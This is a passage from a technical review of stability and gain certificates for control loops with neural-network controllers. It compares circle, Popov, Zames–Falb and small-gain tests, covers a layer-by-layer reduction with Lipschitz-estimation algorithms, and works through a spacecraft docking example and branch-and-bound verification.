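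They tested the criteria on eight loops from the literature by raising a factor that scales the ReLU outputs. The table gives the largest certified factor for six of the loops, with the number of unknowns in brackets. The Popov column refers to the simpler version.

| States, units | Circle | Strengthened circle | Strengthened Popov | Zames–Falb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3 | 20.9 (48) | 39.5 (63) | 9,990 (66) | 435.8 (252) |
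| 3, 4 | 0.524 (10) | 0.682 (38) | 0.682 (42) | 0.553 (48) |
| 8, 4 | 0.0010 (40) | 0.0012 (68) | 0.0015 (72) | 0.0010 (208) |
| 6, 4 | 0.0813 (25) | 0.0814 (53) | 0.0830 (57) | 0.0845 (129) |
| 6, 4 | 0.195 (25) | 0.390 (53) | 0.505 (57) | 0.279 (129) |
| 8, 4 | 0.0966 (40) | 0.123 (68) | 0.146 (72) | 0.104 (208) |

On the other two loops, all the criteria gave practically the same result. The strengthened Popov criterion matched or beat every older test on seven of the eight loops, usually with fewer than half as many unknowns as the Zames–Falb test. The exception is the first loop with six states and four units.

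*Strengthened Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Lurie Systems Involving ReLU Neural Networks* repeats the comparison in discrete time, with similar results. For the second loop with six states, the strengthened Popov criterion certifies stability up to a factor of 0.501, while the linear loop with w = v remains stable up to 0.821. The criterion may therefore miss a large part of the stable range.

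None of these loops has more than five units, and the strengthened criteria do not scale much better than the reduced set. Richardson and colleagues count 2n² unknowns for the constraints of the strengthened circle criterion. Some are redundant, because wᵢwⱼ and wⱼwᵢ are the same product and the squares wᵢ² never help. Removing them leaves (3n² − n)/2 unknowns, compared with 2n² − n for the reduced set. Omitting the products (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ) saves only about a quarter of the unknowns in large networks and excludes every unstable plant.

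### One matrix inequality for all layers

Wang and colleagues go back to one number per unit, which is what makes deep networks possible. They compare pairs of trajectories, so that biases cancel. Let hₗ be the outputs of layer l, Wₗ its weight matrix and δhₗ the difference between the outputs on the two trajectories. For any activation function with slopes between 0 and 1,

Σ 2δhₗᵀΛₗ(Wₗδhₗ₋₁ − δhₗ) ≥ 0,

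where each Λₗ is diagonal with nonnegative entries. This is the incremental constraint of the fourth section, summed over all layers.

Besides the network, the loop may contain an uncertain component, such as an actuator whose gain is known only approximately. Let ξ collect the state, the output of the uncertain component and the disturbance d, and let y be the output of the network's last layer. The change in V, the terms |δe|² − γ²|δd|² and the constraints on the uncertain component together form a quadratic function F(δξ, δy). The full test requires

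F(δξ, δy) + Σ 2δhₗᵀΛₗ(Wₗδhₗ₋₁ − δhₗ) < 0

for all nonzero (δξ, δh₁, …, δh_N), where N is the number of layers. In this sum, the first layer's input difference is a linear function of δξ. The matrix has one row for each entry of ξ and one for each unit in the network.

If the test succeeds, any two undisturbed trajectories converge to each other, and γ bounds the incremental ℓ2 gain, which compares differences in e with differences in d. The trajectories may not settle to a constant state if the uncertain component varies over time. Wang and colleagues give the example x(k+1) = gx(k) + b, where g alternates between 0.7 and 0.6. All trajectories approach the same oscillation, between about 2.76b and 2.93b. In a time-invariant loop, a trajectory shifted by one step is also a trajectory, so the distance between successive states shrinks geometrically and the state converges.

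The constraints still allow δhₗ = 0 in every layer for any δξ, so the full test also requires the plant to be stable without the network.

### The small-gain test

The cheapest alternative replaces the whole network by a bound ℓ on its Lipschitz constant, so that |δy| ≤ ℓ|δξ|. The small-gain test then requires

F(δξ, δy) + |δξ|² − |δy|²/ℓ² < 0.

Its size depends only on ξ and the width of the last layer. However, the inequality for ℓ does not show in which direction the output moves, which is why the small-gain condition failed for the stable one-unit loop in the third section.

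The small-gain test that Wang and colleagues use for comparison is weaker than it needs to be. They fix the weight on the Lipschitz inequality at 1, although the solver could choose any nonnegative weight if it were added as one more unknown. This matters for gain bounds because the term |δe|² in F prevents the solver from compensating by rescaling everything else. They also measure the network's input by the whole of ξ, although the networks in their experiments take only the plant's state as input. These two choices may account for part of the improvement they report over small-gain tests.

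### A test that depends on the last two layers

Their decomposition separates the plant from the network through an intermediate quadratic function

Y(δξ, δy) = δξᵀY₁δξ + 2δξᵀY₃δy + δyᵀY₂δy.

The full test succeeds exactly when some Y satisfies two conditions. F must be smaller than Y for every nonzero (δξ, δy), and Y plus the sum of the layer constraints must be negative for every nonzero (δξ, δh₁, …, δh_N). The second condition implies that the real network satisfies Y ≤ 0, so −Y acts as a multiplier for the entire network. The small-gain test fixes Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/ℓ² and Y₃ = 0. A nonzero Y₃ can express that the output moves with the input, information that was missing in the one-unit loop above.

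The second condition still involves every unit. To shrink it, Wang and colleagues fix Y₁ and the matrices Λₗ for all layers except the last. They then eliminate the layers one by one with Schur complements. A block matrix [A, B; Bᵀ, C] is negative definite exactly when A and C − BᵀA⁻¹B are, so the smaller matrix C − BᵀA⁻¹B can replace the larger one. Starting from Ξ₁ = Y₁, this gives

Ξₗ₊₁ = −2Λₗ − ΛₗWₗΞₗ⁻¹WₗᵀΛₗ.

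In the first step, Wₗ is the matrix that maps δξ to the first layer's inputs. A second recursion tracks the direct link between input and output that Y₃ creates. The computation only handles matrices the size of one or two layers.

The remaining matrix inequality has one row for each entry of ξ and for each unit in the last two layers. For the one-state plant in the experiments and a network with 5,000 layers of 50 units, it has 104 rows instead of 250,004. The result depends on the choice of Y₁ and the earlier Λₗ, because the solver can no longer adjust them together with P.

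### Choosing the weights for the earlier layers

Wang and colleagues take these Λₗ from algorithms that estimate Lipschitz constants. The basic one is the fourth section's LipSDP, which for a deep network minimises ℓ subject to

−|δξ|² + |δy|²/ℓ² + Σ 2δhₗᵀΛₗ(Wₗδhₗ₋₁ − δhₗ) < 0.

Its matrix also grows with the number of layers, so they use faster substitutes:

- EP-LipSDP rewrites the problem in terms of eigenvalues without changing the optimal bound. First-order methods can then solve it with much less memory than an interior-point method.
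- ECLipsE solves one small semidefinite program per layer. It chooses Λₗ to make Ξₗ₊₁ as negative as possible in the directions that the next layer's weights use. Memory stays constant as depth grows, while time grows in proportion to depth.
- ECLipsE-Fast uses the formula Λₗ = I/t, where t is the largest singular value of WₗΞₗ⁻¹Wₗᵀ.

The formula in ECLipsE-Fast guarantees that the Lipschitz bound never exceeds the product of the layers' largest singular values. With this formula, the last term of the recursion is at most I/t, so Ξₗ₊₁ is at most −2I/t + I/t = −I/t. Applying this inequality layer by layer gives the guarantee. Later variants, including ECLipsE-GC, use other formulas that often give tighter bounds with a similar amount of computation.

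### Alternating refinement

A Lipschitz algorithm normally measures all directions of the input equally, though the plant may be more sensitive to some than to others. The refinement adjusts Y₁ to account for this. For a chosen γ, each round has three steps:

1. With Y₁ fixed, a Lipschitz algorithm computes Λₗ for all layers except the last. To use a general Y₁, one picks R with RᵀR = −Y₁ and runs the standard algorithm on the rescaled input Rξ.
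2. With these fixed, a small semidefinite program chooses P, Λ_N, Y₂ and Y₃ to minimise a number ν, which measures by how much the plant's condition fails. If ν is negative, the loop has a certificate.
3. Otherwise, a second program keeps Y₂, Y₃ and every Λₗ fixed and chooses new values for Y₁ and P. Eliminating the layers from last to first reduces the network's condition to a single upper limit on Y₁.

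The third step never increases ν, but the next round may, because the Lipschitz algorithm in the first step does not minimise ν. The procedure stops after at most ten rounds, and in the experiments a few were usually enough. If it fails, the full test might still succeed.

### From 20 to 5,000 layers

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two stable plants, one with one state and the other with five, each with an uncertain component. The networks had 50 units per layer. Each cell below gives the smallest certified incremental gain for the one-state plant, then for the five-state plant.

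| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 6.48 / 7.76 | 6.41 / 7.68 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Refinement with EP-LipSDP | 6.51 / 7.91 | 6.46 / 7.75 | 6.49 / 7.98 | Out of memory |
| Refinement with ECLipsE | 6.88 / 8.25 | 6.55 / 7.90 | 6.74 / 8.18 | Over an hour |
| Refinement with ECLipsE-GC | 7.75 / 8.85 | 7.03 / 8.54 | 7.88 / 8.75 | 6.92 / 7.72 |
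| Small gain with EP-LipSDP | 7.40 / 9.82 | 7.14 / 9.20 | 7.35 / 9.72 | Out of memory |
| Small gain with ECLipsE-GC | 9.28 / 10.74 | 8.11 / 10.73 | 9.47 / 11.40 | 7.61 / 10.29 |

Chordal-DeepSDP, which splits the full test's matrix into overlapping blocks, gives the same bounds and also runs out of memory at 80 layers or more. At 60 layers, the refinement with EP-LipSDP closed 93 per cent of the gap between the small-gain and full tests for the one-state plant and 95 per cent for the five-state plant.

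The choice of Lipschitz algorithm can matter as much as the refinement. For the one-state plant and a 20-layer network, a plain small-gain test with EP-LipSDP gives 7.40, better than the 7.75 from the refinement with ECLipsE-GC. At 5,000 layers, only the closed-form algorithms finished. There is no full-test result at that depth, so we cannot tell from these figures how much tighter the bounds of 6.92 and 7.72 could be.

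Wang and colleagues measured computing time on narrower networks, with 20 units per layer and up to 120 layers. The refinement took about as long as the small-gain tests. These times cover one run at the final γ and exclude the search for it, which used steps of 0.01.

The full test is itself conservative, because it uses no constraints between units. In the fourth section's three-unit network, diagonal constraints overestimated the Lipschitz constant by 6 per cent, which gives some idea of how conservative the test is. Nobody has measured this conservatism for networks with thousands of units.

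### A spacecraft docking controller

The last example models a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another in orbit, with four states and two thrusters. The spacecraft drifts without control, so the network cannot be the only controller in a test of this kind. A linear controller stabilises the spacecraft, and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 units adds a correction. Each thruster's gain may be off by up to 5 per cent.

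| Method | Bound on the incremental gain |
|---|---|
| Full test | 1.15 |
| Refinement with EP-LipSDP | 1.23 |
| Refinement with ECLipsE | 1.38 |
| Small gain with EP-LipSDP | 1.79 |
| Small gain with ECLipsE | 1.96 |

The refinement comes within 7 per cent of the full test, but it saves less computation here than in the deep networks. The network has two outputs, which also pass through tanh, so the full matrix has 522 rows and the reduced one has 266. The amount of computation the method needs depends on the widths of the last two layers, so it saves little for a wide, shallow controller.

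### Branch and bound over the states

Branch and bound also bounds each unit separately, but recovers accuracy by dividing the state space. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN takes a given controller and a given V and checks that V decreases on a box of states. The verifier bounds each ReLU that may switch by one line above and one below, combines these bounds through the network with about as much computation as a gradient requires, and halves the box if the result is inconclusive. Fewer units can switch in a smaller box, so the bounds tighten, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) already covered pendulums and quadrotors, and *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) gave the first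 formal neural certificate for a planar quadrotor that relies on lidar measurements. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) included the splitting in training, which made verification over 11 times faster and the certified region 164 times larger on its largest system, also a planar quadrotor with output feedback. The 2026 tutorial works through a two-state oscillator. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of states. Ten intervals per state variable make 100 boxes for two states and a million for six. The complete set of conditions instead grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units, and one program must contain all 2ⁿ of them before the solver starts. Branch and bound splits only the boxes it cannot settle and checks them independently, so an easy problem may need few boxes even with a large network,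 but someone must supply V first.
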